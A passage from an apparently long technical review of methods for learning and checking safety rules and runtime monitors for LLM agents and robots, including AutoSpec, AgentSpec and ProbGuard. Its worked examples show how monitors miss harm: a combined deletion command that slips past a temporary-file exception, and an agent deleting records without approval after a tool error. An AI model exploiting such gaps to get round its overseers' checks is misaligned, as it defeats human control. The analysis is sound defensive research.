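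A setting called α controls how readily the algorithm merges states. The table shows the automata the algorithm learned. The state counts of nine, two and five come from the 2021 version, which reports the same experiment.

| Written rule | α | States | Can a wet robot charge straight away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 9 | no |
| None | 4 | 2 | yes |
| Applied by intersection | 4 | 13 | no |
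| Applied by constrained merging | 4 | 5 | no |

At α = 0.4, the model learned the drying requirement from five good runs without any rule. It also learned that the robot must charge in the next step after leaving the carpet, because the robot happened to do so in every demonstration where it crossed the carpet. If this isn't intended, Watanabe and colleagues suggest adding more demonstrations.

At α = 4, the model has one state that loops on empty squares, water and carpet, and another that the robot reaches by charging. The probability of charging next is 0.12 whether the robot is wet or dry. The model has no arrow for lava, because no demonstration entered lava and merging cannot create an arrow for an event that never occurred. It lost only the requirement to dry off before charging, which depends on the order of events that do occur in the demonstrations. Watanabe and colleagues are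 therefore slightly too harsh when they write that this model has no regard for safety. They consider the choice of α an open problem, so an engineer can't rely on finding a setting like 0.4.

The written rule has two parts:

G ¬lava ∧ G(water → X φ₁₀),

where φₖ = ¬charge ∧ (carpet ∨ X φₖ₋₁) and φ₀ = ¬charge. The symbol ∨ means "or". After leaving the water, the robot may not charge at the next step, and unless that step is on the carpet, it may not charge at the step after that either, and so on. A robot that waits long enough counts as dry. Watanabe and colleagues describe the waiting time as ten steps, but the formula as written forbids charging for 11. This matches the size of the safety automaton, whose 12 states are one for a dry robot and 11 for a wet one.

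Both methods produced automata that satisfy the rule and accept all five demonstrations. The average error in the probabilities was 1.65 × 10⁻³ with intersection and 7.42 × 10⁻⁵ with constrained merging, about 22 times smaller.

Intersection produces the larger model because it keeps all 12 safety states and adds a final one for a robot that has charged. Constrained merging uses only the safety states that some demonstration reached. Its five-state model can't count 11 steps of waiting, so it must reject a robot that dries off by waiting. The rule permits waiting, but the task as Watanabe and colleagues describe it requires the robot to dry off on the carpet, so the five-state model is closer to the real task.

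They also compared the methods on larger samples drawn from a known automaton, with α at 0.6 and at 5. Constrained merging gave the most accurate probabilities and the smallest automata, and none of its models broke the rule. The proof already guarantees that last result, so it mainly confirms that the program works as intended. It is unclear how fast constrained merging is, because it is faster than the alternatives according to the 2021 version and slower according to the 2025 version. Speed hardly matters at this scale, since ordinary merging took less than 0.01 seconds on the five demonstrations. The method in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, which searches for a logical formula, took 95 seconds.

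### How many negative traces a rule can replace

The robot experiments don't compare a written rule with labelled unsafe runs. Damas and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2006, with essentially the same restriction on merges. Their program learns models of software from accepted and rejected runs. When a merge would allow new behaviour, the program shows the user an example to accept or reject, and each rejection adds a negative trace.

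For a phone system, the program started with six accepted and three rejected runs. Without a rule, it collected 19 more rejections and still learned a wrong model. With one rule, it learned the right model after six more rejections. For a mine pump, one rule reduced the number of rejections from four to none. The gain was smaller for a train system, where five rules reduced the number from five to two.

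These results come from favourable conditions. A program with access to the correct model answered all the questions, so no answer was wrong. The rules were also correct, because the tool inferred them from initial runs that covered every transition of the target model. Rules that engineers write by hand could be wrong.

### What a written prohibition doesn't cover

The guarantee covers what the formula forbids, which may differ from what its author meant to forbid. Both approval rules for the record-deleting agent fit the same formula, ¬*d* ∧ G(¬*approved* → X ¬*d*). They differ only in whether a deletion makes *approved* false again. Someone who reviews the formula but not the definition of *approved* can't tell whether the rule allows *add*, an approval followed by two deletions.

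Watanabe and colleagues provide an unintended example. In another experiment, a robot mixes a cocktail, and the rule in words is never to observe the third liquor before the first two. The formula is

G(*o*₂ → X(¬*o*₀ ∧ ¬*o*₁)),

which only forbids the first two liquors in the step right after the third. If the robot pours the third liquor first and then pauses for a step, it may pour the others without breaking the formula. The learned model may still have the right order, but if so, the three demonstrations are responsible for it. In one run, the robot moved the third bottle to a more convenient place before it had poured one of the others. Watanabe and colleagues explain this as a way to save time if a person intervenes, but elsewhere they write that the rule keeps the robot from picking up that bottle early.

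Some rules need more memory than a finite automaton has. If two approvals in a row should cover two later deletions, as in *aadd*, the safety automaton has to count unused approvals, which is impossible with a fixed number of states unless the count has a limit. If each approval applies to a particular record, the automaton must track which records are approved. For 20 records, this takes more than a million states, one for every possible set of approved records.

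Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies automata with extra memory for such cases, such as a separate counter for each payment recipient. These automata can enforce a spending limit per recipient as the agent runs. Combining them with constrained merging would be harder. Two runs that approved different records would be in different safety states, so the algorithm could merge few states.

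Ray also proves which rules a program can enforce by checking each action before it happens, provided the program never interferes with a run that obeys the rule. These are exactly the safety rules for which the program's automaton can recognise which beginnings of a run are permitted. "Every payment must eventually be confirmed" isn't one of them, because the program can't undo a payment once the agent has made it, and blocking the payment would interfere with an agent that would have confirmed it.

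A correct rule can still fail if the symbols in the trace are wrong or incomplete. One of Ray's examples forbids emailing personal information to anyone who isn't on an approved list. A program can check the list, but whether a text contains personal information is a judgement that a classifier will sometimes get wrong, so the guarantee holds only for runs that the classifier labels correctly. Likewise, if the trace leaves out record numbers, neither approval rule can catch the deletion of the wrong record.

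The learned model's protection against hazards that nobody wrote down depends on the demonstrations. If emailing has its own symbol and no demonstration contains it, both methods reject every run in which the agent emails the database to a stranger. They offer no such protection against dangerous combinations of familiar actions. For example, without the drying rule, aggressive merging let the robot charge while wet.

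## Learning the prohibitions from labelled runs

A written rule protects only against hazards somebody thought of. If reviewers have labelled some recorded runs as unsafe, a program can search for rules that the unsafe runs break and the acceptable runs obey. An engineer can enforce a learned rule just like a written one, but it is still a guess from a finite number of recorded runs.

### Choosing constraints that reject every negative trace

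Chesani and colleagues present the simplest form of the method in a program called NegDis, which picks its rules from a fixed set of templates in Declare, a process-modelling language. Three of these templates are enough for the record-deleting agent: "*x* occurs", "the run starts with *x*" and "no *y* before the first *x*". Filling the slots with *r*, *a* and *d* gives 3 + 3 + 6 = 12 constraints, including the approval rule, "no *d* before the first *a*".

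NegDis works in three steps:

1. Keep the constraints that every positive trace satisfies. These are the compatible constraints.
2. For each negative trace, list the compatible constraints that reject it. Chesani and colleagues call these the trace's "sheriffs".
3. Choose a set of constraints that contains at least one sheriff for every negative trace.

Suppose the log contains the accepted runs *rad* and *rrad* and the unsafe run *rd*. Seven of the 12 constraints are compatible, meaning that they allow both accepted runs. Five of these also allow *rd*, for example "the run starts with *r*". The other two, "*a* occurs" and "no *d* before the first *a*", reject *rd*, so either is enough to separate the unsafe run from the accepted ones.

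The user therefore has to tell NegDis whether to look for the most general model, the most specific one or the simplest one. One model is more general than another if it accepts every run that the other accepts and at least one more. Here, two models tie for most general. "*A* occurs" accepts *da* and rejects *r*, while the approval rule does the reverse, so neither is more general than the other. Each consists of one constraint, so they are also equally simple.

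The most specific model uses both constraints, because the formal definition uses only constraints that reject at least one negative trace. In one worked example, Chesani and colleagues also add compatible constraints that reject no negative traces. Doing the same here would mean using all seven constraints. All four models in the table accept *rad* and *rrad* and reject *rd*. The counts are again out of the 120 possible runs of one to four actions.

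| Constraints in the model | Kind of choice | Safe runs accepted (of 62) | Unsafe runs accepted (of 58) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* occurs | most general | 58 | 32 |
| no *d* before the first *a* | most general | 62 | 0 |
| both of the above | most specific | 58 | 0 |
| all seven compatible constraints | most specific, as in the worked example | 7 | 0 |

The first model allows the agent to delete a record and ask for approval afterwards. The third model wrongly rejects *r*, a safe run without an approval. The fourth also rejects *ad* and *ard*, because it accepts only runs that start with a read.

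Adding one more unsafe run can settle the tie, depending on the run. The run *rdad* starts with a read and contains all three actions, so the approval rule is the only compatible constraint that rejects it. If *rdad* is added to the log, every solution must include the approval rule, and the most general solution is that rule alone. Adding *rrd* instead would change nothing, because it has the same two sheriffs as *rd*.

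Negative traces make the model stricter in RPNI but more permissive in NegDis. In NegDis, the positive traces alone determine which constraints are compatible, and without negative traces a program could keep them all. With negative traces, it can keep only the constraints needed to reject those traces, so the model accepts more runs.

### Four constraints instead of 323

The paper's best test on real data uses 157 runs of a cervical cancer screening programme in Italy. An expert had labelled 55 as following the screening protocol and 102 as departing from it. NegDis found four constraints that accept all 55 and reject all 102. DeclareMiner, which learns from positive traces only, also separated the two groups, but with 323 constraints.

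Chesani and colleagues then trained on four fifths of the runs and tested on the remaining fifth, repeating this five times. NegDis classified 97.6% of the test runs correctly when set to find the simplest model and 97.4% when set to find the most general one. DeclareMiner reached 96.8%, mainly because it rejected some runs that did follow the protocol. The best and worst of these figures differ by about one run in 157. On this log, the negative traces made the model much shorter but hardly more accurate.

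On the other logs, NegDis did much worse at rejecting negatives. Chesani and colleagues labelled hospital and loan cases as negative if they took longer than the mean or the median. NegDis accepted all the faster cases but rejected only 1.4% to 37% of the slower ones. Constraints on the order of activities can't distinguish a slow case from a faster one that went through the same activities. When a negative trace has no sheriff, NegDis sets it aside and the final model accepts it.

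A single wrong label can also remove the right rule. If a reviewer marks one *rd* as acceptable, the approval rule is no longer compatible, and no number of correctly labelled unsafe runs can restore it. Chesani and colleagues mention the option of requiring constraints to hold for only a certain percentage of the positive traces. That would tolerate the wrong label but also let the program learn rules that forbid rare acceptable runs.

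### Editing expert rules

Companies that run AI agents often already have safety rules, and may prefer to correct them rather than learn a new set. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that corrects existing rules using runs labelled safe or unsafe. The labels could come from ordinary use, for instance when a user approves or refuses an action the agent proposes.

The rules are written in a language that *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced for LLM agents. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. For example, before a bank transfer (trigger), if the recipient isn't a family member (check), the agent must ask the user to confirm (enforcement). The check consists of predicates, yes-or-no tests written as program code. A rule fires when its trigger occurs and all its predicates hold. AutoSpec classifies a run as unsafe if any rule fires at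 any step.

AutoSpec starts with the expert rules and a library of 16 to 24 predicates for each domain. It then repeats four steps:

1. Apply the current rules to all the labelled runs and collect the errors, which are unsafe runs that no rule flagged and safe runs that some rule flagged.
2. Find predicates that separate the missed unsafe runs from the false alarms.
3. Use these predicates to propose edits. An edit can add a condition or an exception to a rule, remove a condition, or add a new rule.
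4. Score every proposal on all the labelled runs and adopt the best one if it improves on the current rules.

The loop stops when the score reaches a target, when no proposal improves it, or after a set number of rounds.

This is a variant of counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a technique for generating programs automatically. One component proposes a program, and another, the verifier, checks it against a specification for all inputs. Any input on which the program fails guides the next proposal. AutoSpec can check edits only against the labelled runs, so an edit that passes agrees better with the log but may still fail on other runs.

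The second step uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules. Given two groups of examples and some facts about them, it searches for a rule that covers every example in one group and none in the other. Ma and colleagues call the missed unsafe runs "positive examples", because the rule should match them, and the false alarms "negative examples", which reverses the usual meaning for traces. AutoSpec takes only the names of useful predicates from the result and builds the edits itself.

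In one of the paper's examples, the rules missed a script that read login credentials and contacted an external server, and wrongly flagged two scripts that used a package manager to fetch information about software. Ma and colleagues say that the program looks for the combination with the fewest predicates, and report that it learned "reads credentials and contacts an external host". But "reads credentials" alone separates the first script from the other two, so by that criterion the program should have learned that shorter rule.

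The broader prohibition would flag every script that reads a password to log in somewhere, which Ma and colleagues regard as harmless. The narrower one would miss a script that reads credentials and copies them to a shared folder. The three scripts are not enough to determine which is right. AutoSpec tests its proposals on the whole log, so it would detect the broader rule's error if the log contained a safe script that reads credentials. It would detect the narrower rule's error only if the log contained the copying script, labelled as unsafe.

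### How an exception can let a harmful command through

Another example in the paper begins with a rule that flags every destructive command. The rule causes false alarms when the agent cleans up temporary files, so AutoSpec adds an exception:

destructive command ∧ ¬temporary file.

The edited rule fires if a command is destructive and does not concern a temporary file, so its effect depends on how the predicate detects temporary files. Wang and colleagues suggest that a predicate for file deletion could search the agent's code for a command such as "rm". Suppose the predicate for temporary files is similarly true whenever a command mentions the folder /tmp.

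| Command | Label | Original rule | With the exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete /tmp/cache | safe | flags it | lets it through |
| delete /data/records | unsafe | flags it | flags it |
| delete /tmp/cache and /data/records | unsafe | flags it | lets it through |

The third command destroys the same records as the second. The exception allows it because it also deletes a temporary folder, and the exception applies to the whole command. If the log contains only commands of the first two kinds, the exception removes every false alarm without allowing any prohibited command, so the labels don't reveal this flaw.

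AutoSpec may adopt the exception even if the log contains the third command. It ranks proposals by F1 first and uses precision and other criteria only to break ties. Suppose the log has ten safe deletions of temporary files, ten unsafe deletions of records and one unsafe command that deletes both. The original rule catches all 11 unsafe commands but raises ten false alarms, so its F1 is 22/32, or 0.69. With the exception, the rule raises no false alarms but misses the command that deletes both, and its F1 rises to 20/21, or 0.95.

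The missed command then becomes a counterexample in the next round. But if every predicate has the same value for it as for the harmless clean-up commands, no edit can catch it without bringing back the ten false alarms, so the loop would stop with the exception in place. If the log contained six missed commands like this one, the rule with the exception would still have the higher F1 (0.77 against 0.76). The original rule would score higher only once there were seven.

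Ma and colleagues point out that the runs still misclassified at the end show where the library needs another predicate. An engineer who examined the missed command could write a test that checks every path in it. People can also read the exception itself, unlike the internal workings of a neural classifier. In a small study, ten practitioners rated AutoSpec's rules 4.97 out of 5 for interpretability, compared with 3.45 for a language model's explanations. But they saw the correct label for each run, so the study doesn't show whether they would have noticed a gap like this one.

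A stricter test for accepting edits could also help. In *SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a language model studies an agent's failures and edits the agent's safeguards, which consist of a system prompt, a set of rules, a memory of past failures and a policy for tool use. *SHE* keeps a set of edits only if the safety score rises and the task-completion score doesn't fall. The temporary-file exception would fail this test on its own because it doesn't improve safety. It could still pass as part of a larger set, because the safety score covers all the tasks together and edits that stop two unsafe runs can outweigh an exception that lets one through.

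Qu and colleagues used 15 tasks from a safety benchmark to develop the edits and reserved another 185 for the final test. Attacks succeeded 34.6% of the time without safeguards, 8.6% with the initial safeguards and 5.5% after editing. Most of the protection came from the initial safeguards. When Qu and colleagues restored the original rules and kept the other edits, the attack success rate rose to 6.4%, so the edited rules account for only a small part of the improvement.

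### AutoSpec on 291 runs

Ma and colleagues tested AutoSpec on agents that execute code and on simulated household robots. The code domain has 191 runs. The 91 unsafe runs come from a benchmark covering 25 categories of risk. The robot domain has 100 runs, 52 of them unsafe. These labels indicate whether a run was safe, whereas the labels in many collections of agent runs indicate task failure.

| Rules | Precision | Recall | F1 | False alarms | Missed unsafe runs |
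|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, expert rules | 0.544 | 0.974 | 0.698 | 31 | 1 |
| Code, after AutoSpec | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 2 | 0 |
| Robot, expert rules | 1.000 | 0.327 | 0.493 | 0 | 35 |
| Robot, after AutoSpec | 0.925 | 0.942 | 0.933 | 4 | 3 |

In the code domain, AutoSpec narrowed rules that were too broad, and false alarms fell from 31 to 2, which is the advertised reduction of up to 94%. In the robot domain, it broadened rules that were too narrow, so missed unsafe runs fell from 35 to 3, though false alarms rose from 0 to 4. A language model that judged the runs itself after seeing five examples of each class reached an F1 of 0.813 on code and 0.881 on robots.

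The expert robot rules did surprisingly badly. Wang and colleagues reported that their own rules stopped every hazardous robot task in ten categories, but they wrote those rules from detailed descriptions of the same risks. The agents in the two studies also used different language models, so the results aren't directly comparable.

The safe code runs may have made the task easier than it would be in practice. Ma and colleagues prompted a language model to generate harmless operations that resemble the unsafe categories but avoid triggering the security predicates. AutoSpec then learned rules made of such predicates. The expert rules still flagged many of these runs, so some of the difficulty remained. But an agent's ordinary work would include harmless commands not designed to avoid the predicates, and these could cause more false alarms.

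Ma and colleagues also removed parts of AutoSpec one at a time in the code domain:

| Version | F1 | Rounds | Edits tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.98 | 4 | 319 |
| Without inductive logic programming | 0.20 | 2 | 197 |
| Without edits that combine several changes | 0.72 | 10 | 300 |
| Without special new rules for the remaining missed runs | 0.97 | 6 | 677 |

The second version ranks predicates by simple statistics about which runs they cover. The claim that inductive logic programming gives up to 4.8 times the F1 comes from comparing it with this version (0.980 against 0.203). That experiment started from a minimal rule that flagged nothing, which Ma and colleagues describe as a deliberate stress test. In the robot domain, where both versions started from the expert rules, the scores were 0.933 with inductive logic programming and 0.758 without it. Inductive logic programming therefore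 contributes less, though still substantially, when the program is used as intended.

All the scores in this comparison come from the same runs that AutoSpec used to choose its edits. They show that the search finds rules that fit the labels well, but a rule can fit because it reflects peculiarities of those runs.

### What AutoSpec achieved on unseen runs

Ma and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that the headline results, 0.98 and 0.93, come from held-out runs, which AutoSpec had not used for learning. The expert robot rules missed 35 unsafe runs at a recall of 0.327, so the test set must have contained 52 unsafe runs. The data has only 52 unsafe robot runs in total, which would leave none for learning.

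The code figures are also inconsistent. AutoSpec missed no unsafe runs, and its precision of 0.960 with two false alarms means that it correctly flagged 48. The expert rules missed one unsafe run and had a recall of 0.974, which implies a total of only 38. The two rows therefore can't describe the same set of runs, although the 94% reduction compares them directly. Both headline F1 scores also match those that Ma and colleagues report elsewhere for the runs used in learning.

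Ma and colleagues provide clearer evidence in a separate experiment. They randomly split the runs in each domain, learned rules from 70% of them and tested the rules on the other 30%.

| Domain | F1 on the runs used for learning | F1 on unseen runs | Precision on unseen runs | Recall on unseen runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.973 | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.917 |
| Robot | 0.889 | 0.842 | 0.800 | 0.889 |

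These results are good, and they estimate AutoSpec's performance better than the headline figures do. In the code domain, the rules raised no false alarms but missed about one unsafe run in 12. The robot test set had only 30 runs. Its figures are consistent with 18 unsafe and 12 safe runs, with two unsafe runs missed and four safe ones wrongly flagged. The rules would then have raised false alarms on a third of the safe runs, while the rules they replaced raised none.

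A random split also tests a limited kind of generalisation. The code data contain up to four unsafe runs from each risk category, so a category in the test set usually had examples among the runs used for learning. A rule that catches one way of reading a system file may catch another. The experiment doesn't show how well the rules would work on a kind of attack missing from the log, or on a harmful command that resembles a learned exception.

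Qu and colleagues tested how well safeguards generalise by applying those developed on one benchmark to AgentHarm, a separate benchmark in which users ask agents for harmful help. The average harm score fell from 19.8% with the initial safeguards to 9.8% with the edited ones. But the edits changed prompts, memory and tool policies as well as rules, so this result doesn't establish how well learned rules generalise on their own.

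### A harmful order of harmless steps

Ma and colleagues note that many risks come from combinations of actions. An agent may have good reasons to read credentials or to call an external service, but if it does the first and then the second, it may be leaking the credentials. Their rules, however, fire on single events, so they can't take earlier actions into account.

For the record-deleting agent, a rule based only on the current action can do no better than flag every deletion. This catches all 58 unsafe runs of up to four actions, but also flags 32 of the 62 safe ones. Adding an exception for approval doesn't help, because approval and deletion are separate events and the exception would never apply to a deletion.

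The paper is inconsistent about whether a rule can combine predicates from different steps. It requires the predicates in a combination to hold on the same event, but in its example of the stolen credentials, the two predicates hold at different steps. If they must hold on the same event, the learned rule can't catch a script that reads the credentials in one step and sends them in the next.

Even the looser definition wouldn't capture order. A rule that flags any run with a deletion and no approval would catch only 26 of the 58 unsafe runs. It would miss the other 32, including *da*, because they contain an approval, but only after the first deletion. Chesani and colleagues' vocabulary can express the difference because one of its templates requires one action to come before another.

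AutoSpec could express the approval rule by adding a predicate such as *approved* to the temporal-logic formula. The rule "deletion ∧ ¬approved" can then be checked at the deletion alone. AgentSpec allows this because a predicate function can take the whole run so far as input. Ma and colleagues also say that predicates can already encode history, and they leave temporal operators to future work. But someone has to write the predicate before learning begins, so AutoSpec could learn from the labels only that the predicate matters for deletions.

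Sometimes a rule can detect the danger from the last step alone. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot told to find a mug, fill it with water, pick it up, find a laptop and pour. Each step is harmless in other circumstances. Their rule checks the target just before the robot pours, and stops the robot unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. The check doesn't depend on how the mug was filled. A rule can't judge a deletion this way, because a deletion looks the same whether or not a supervisor has approved it.

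AutoSpec's results provide little evidence about the order of events. The code runs average 1.4 events, so most have no order to learn. The robot runs are longer, averaging 5.1 events, but many of their hazards, such as carrying liquid near electronics, can be recognised from the robot's current state alone.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, tested rules about the sequence of actions more directly. Their agents handled customer service for a shop and an airline. One policy requires an agent to identify a user before it looks up an order, and their rule also requires the order to belong to that user. Averaged over open-weight language models and benchmarks, agents conformed to the policies 37.8% of the time without safeguards, 82.3% with AgentSpec rules and 100% with the sequence rules. The 100% is expected, since the program blocks every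 call that breaks its specification. The AgentSpec figure also depends on how well Kamath and colleagues translated the policies into AgentSpec.

These order-aware rules come from written policies, not labelled runs. *MENTOR* (2026) also takes its rules on the order of tool calls from a written manual. *AgentLTL* (2026) similarly uses temporal logic to block calls that would break a constraint on the order of the agent's actions.

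A natural next step would be to let AutoSpec choose from ordering constraints like those in Declare, and Ma and colleagues say that their loop would work with a richer rule language. But a library of 20 predicates gives 380 constraints of the form "no *y* before the first *x*", and most logs contain few unsafe runs. Many of the 380 could therefore separate the labelled runs by coincidence, just as "*a* occurs" did with *rad*, *rrad* and *rd*. Ruling them out would require unsafe runs such as *rdad*, which contain all the right steps in the wrong order.

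## Estimating the probability of reaching an unsafe state

A rule that fires when an agent is about to delete a record can prevent the harm, but a rule against collisions doesn't help if it fires when the car hits something. *Pro2Guard* (Wang and Sun, 2025) describes a monitor that estimates at every step how likely the run is to reach an unsafe state, and intervenes if the estimate is too high. A 2026 revision renames the monitor ProbGuard.

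An engineer writes down which states are unsafe, as with any prohibition. The program then learns from recorded runs how the agent tends to reach them. RPNI uses unsafe runs to block merges, whereas ProbGuard counts them. If no recorded run reached an unsafe state, the program has no data on how likely the agent is to reach it.

### From recorded runs to a Markov chain

The abstraction describes the current situation with predicates. The rule "never run the microwave with a fork inside" needs only two predicates, whether the fork is in the microwave and whether the microwave is on. These give four symbolic states, and the state where both predicates are true is unsafe. In general, *k* predicates give up to 2^*k* states. The abstraction leaves out the robot's actions and everything else in the kitchen, so a trace becomes a sequence of symbolic states.

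The program counts how often one state follows another and turns the counts into probabilities. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. In ProbGuard's stove example, the log contains 184 transitions out of one state, and 31 of them lead to a particular next state. The chain gives that transition a probability of 31/184, or 16.85%. The 2025 version has the same counts in a chain about the fork and the microwave.

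### Transitions missing from the log

A transition that never occurred in the log would get a probability of zero, as if it were impossible. Wang and Sun avoid this with Laplace smoothing, which adds a constant to every count. The revision sets the constant to 1, as Cho and colleagues did when they measured how surprising each step of a run was. Only transitions that the engineer has declared possible receive the extra count, so smoothing doesn't, for example, give a positive probability to undoing an irreversible change.

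Smoothing hardly affects states with many records. With four possible next states, 31/184, or 16.85%, would become (31 + 1)/(184 + 4), or 17.02%. It matters much more for rare states. Suppose one of four possible next states is unsafe and has never occurred. After 500 recorded transitions, its estimated probability is 1/504, or 0.2%. After two transitions, it is 1/6, or 17%. If the monitor intervenes when the risk is above 10%, it will do so in every such state with fewer than six recorded transitions. This is cautious, but the interventions would be due only to a shortage of data.

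### From the next step to the rest of the run

The monitor needs the probability of ever reaching the unsafe state, which can be much higher than the probability of reaching it in the next step. Let *h*(*s*) be this probability from state *s*. It is 1 for the unsafe state and 0 for the end of a safe run. For any other state, it is the average over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities:

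*h*(*s*) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*) · *h*(*s*′).

Suppose that, at each step before it has approval, the record-deleting agent has a 60% chance of reading, which leaves it in the same state, a 30% chance of obtaining approval, an 8% chance of finishing and a 2% chance of deleting without approval. No violation is possible after approval, so the probability *h* of a violation during the run satisfies *h* = 0.6*h* + 0.02. This gives *h* = 5%, compared with a 2% risk at each step.

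A program called a model checker solves these equations and compares the result with a threshold. Wang and Sun write the requirement as, for instance,

*P*≤0.05 [F unsafe],

where F means "eventually". In their microwave example, the risk is 4% at first and rises to 34% once the fork is in the microwave. The monitor therefore intervenes two steps before the unsafe state. It can stop the robot, ask the user, take a set action such as slowing down, or tell the language model about the risk and ask it to reconsider.

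The record-deleting agent gets no such warning. Its risk stays at 5% however often it reads, then jumps to 100% when it deletes without approval. A threshold below 5% would stop every run at the start, and a higher one would stop a run only after the unapproved deletion. Prediction helps only if dangerous runs first pass through a riskier state that the predicates can distinguish from the others. For the approval rule, checking for approval just before each deletion works better than prediction.

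Running the model checker at each step takes about 430 milliseconds. Because the chain has few states, the program can compute all the risks beforehand and look them up, which reduces the delay to between 5 and 29 milliseconds.

### Household robots

Wang and Sun tested the monitor on simulated household robots using tasks from SafeAgentBench, a benchmark of hazards such as putting metal in a microwave. They compared it with rules written in AgentSpec. The figures below are from the 2025 version. A run can count as both unsafe and completed.

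| Safeguard | Unsafe runs | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| AgentSpec rules | 19.79% | 59.38% |
| Stop when risk exceeds 10% | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Stop when risk exceeds 30% | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop when risk exceeds 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop when risk exceeds 70% | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Ask the model to reconsider when risk exceeds 10% | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The lowest threshold prevented nearly all harm, but the robot finished only about one task in ten. With thresholds of 50% and 70%, the monitor did worse than the AgentSpec rules on both safety and task completion. The rules halved the number of unsafe runs without reducing completion, so predicting unsafe states was an advantage only for users willing to give up many completed tasks.

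Asking the model to reconsider gave a better balance between safety and task completion than stopping it. The robot completed 47.74% of all tasks in this setting. The abstract's figure of "up to 80.4% task completion" is a share of the tasks completed without any safeguard. Its 93.6% reduction in unsafe runs at the lowest threshold is also relative to the unprotected robot.

The program learned a separate chain for each task or environment, so the results don't show how well a chain predicts danger in a task it wasn't learned from. Wang and Sun also left out personal assistants that handle email and banking, because their behaviour in benchmarks is too easy to predict. An agent that manages a customer database is more like those assistants than like a kitchen robot.

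### Simulated driving

The second domain was a simulated self-driving car in seven scenarios, each involving a collision or a breach of a traffic law. Some of these laws concern timing, such as a requirement to slow down within two time steps of a yellow light. A predicate about the present moment can't express such laws, so Wang and Sun added one that uses the last 100 time steps to record whether the car has broken the law.

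In the revision, the threshold is the lowest acceptable probability of staying safe, so a threshold of 0.7 corresponds to a 30% risk. The table converts all thresholds to risk. The false-alarm rates come from the revision, and the other columns come from the 2025 version.

| Alarm when risk exceeds | Scenarios predicted (of 7) | Warning time | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7 | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |
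| 50% | 7 | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 70% | 1 | 0.35 seconds | 0% |

The 2025 abstract reports perfect prediction of accidents up to 38.66 seconds ahead. In the revision, the false-alarm rate at the threshold for that result is 100%, so the monitor predicts every accident only because it raises an alarm in every run.

The collision probabilities for one scenario, a left turn across oncoming traffic, may explain why. The estimated risk is 47.15% when the car is almost stationary with nobody ahead, 41.58% when it is moving with nobody ahead, and 56.78% when it is moving and a vehicle with right of way is ahead. All three exceed 30%, so a monitor with that threshold raises an alarm in every one of these states. With a 50% threshold, it raises an alarm only in the third state, the one that should cause concern.

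The estimates are so high partly because the experiment used scenarios already known to produce violations. A 42% risk on a clear road applies to those scenarios and would be far too high for ordinary driving. Wang and Sun also suggest that moving more confidently on a clear road may reduce the risk, since 41.58% is lower than 47.15%. The chain doesn't support that conclusion, because it shows only which states tend to precede collisions. For example, a car may be almost stationary because it has already reached the dangerous part of the junction.

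The driving experiment measured only predictions. It didn't test whether an intervention after the alarm would have prevented the violation.

### What the statistical guarantee covers

ProbGuard comes with a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. The estimated risk is within ε of the true risk with probability at least 1 − δ, where the error ε and the failure probability δ are chosen in advance. The failure probability accounts for the chance that the recorded runs are unrepresentative.

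The proof first bounds the error in the estimated transition probabilities. Each state must have enough recorded transitions that the probability of any of its estimates being far from the true value is at most δ divided by the number of states. Adding these probabilities over all states shows that the chance of any estimate being far off is at most δ.

The proof then bounds how much these errors can grow when the model checker combines them. Suppose there is a fork in the microwave, and at each step the robot switches the microwave on with probability 1%, takes the fork out with probability 9%, and otherwise leaves things as they are. The risk that it switches the microwave on with the fork inside is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.09), or 10%. If the estimates are 2% and 8%, each is off by one percentage point, but the estimated risk is 20%. A "conditioning number" *B* limits this growth, so the program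 has to estimate each transition probability to within ε/*B*.

This can take a lot of data. In an example with ten states, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, a state with 400 recorded transitions needs about 1,087. That calculation comes from the 2025 version and leaves out *B*. The revision includes *B*, and its requirement grows at least with the square of *B*. The revision also acknowledges that its experiments used only 30 traces, fewer than the guarantee requires.

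The guarantee rests on several assumptions. The recorded runs must be independent and come from the same mix of tasks and environments as future runs. The engineer must have listed the possible transitions correctly. The agent's behaviour must be a Markov chain over the symbolic states, so that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. That last assumption fails if reads before and after approval share a state, as they did when Cho and colleagues merged states by the last action.

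### When two situations share a symbolic state

Even a perfectly accurate chain can understate the risk in some runs, because its probabilities are averages over runs that the predicates don't distinguish. Suppose the log contains 1,000 runs in which the record-deleting agent has asked for approval but not yet received it. In 50 of them the approval tool returned an error, and in 40 of those the agent deleted the record anyway. In the other 950 the tool worked, and the agent never deleted without approval. If the predicates record only whether the agent has approval, all 1,000 runs are in the same state. The estimated risk is then 40/1,000, or 4%, for every run, although the true risk is 80% after an error and 0% otherwise.

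| Symbolic states | Alarm when risk exceeds | Harmful runs caught (of 40) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for both situations | 3% | 40 | 960 |
| One for both situations | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| One for each situation | 5% | 40 | 10 |

No threshold can fix the problem with the shared state, since the monitor has to stop either all the runs or none. More data doesn't help either, because a million runs in the same proportions would only bring the estimate even closer to 4%, which is the correct average. The PAC guarantee is about that average, and the revision acknowledges that the guarantee doesn't cover an inadequate abstraction.

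The average also depends on how often each situation occurs. If the approval tool starts returning an error in half of all runs, the risk in the shared state rises to 40%, but a chain learned from the old log would still give 4%.

This is over-generalisation again, although the model gives a probability instead of accepting or rejecting. The log contains the 40 unsafe runs with correct labels, but the chain can't use them to tell the two situations apart. An engineer would have to know that tool errors matter and add a predicate for them.

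### Learning the predicates with TriCEGAR

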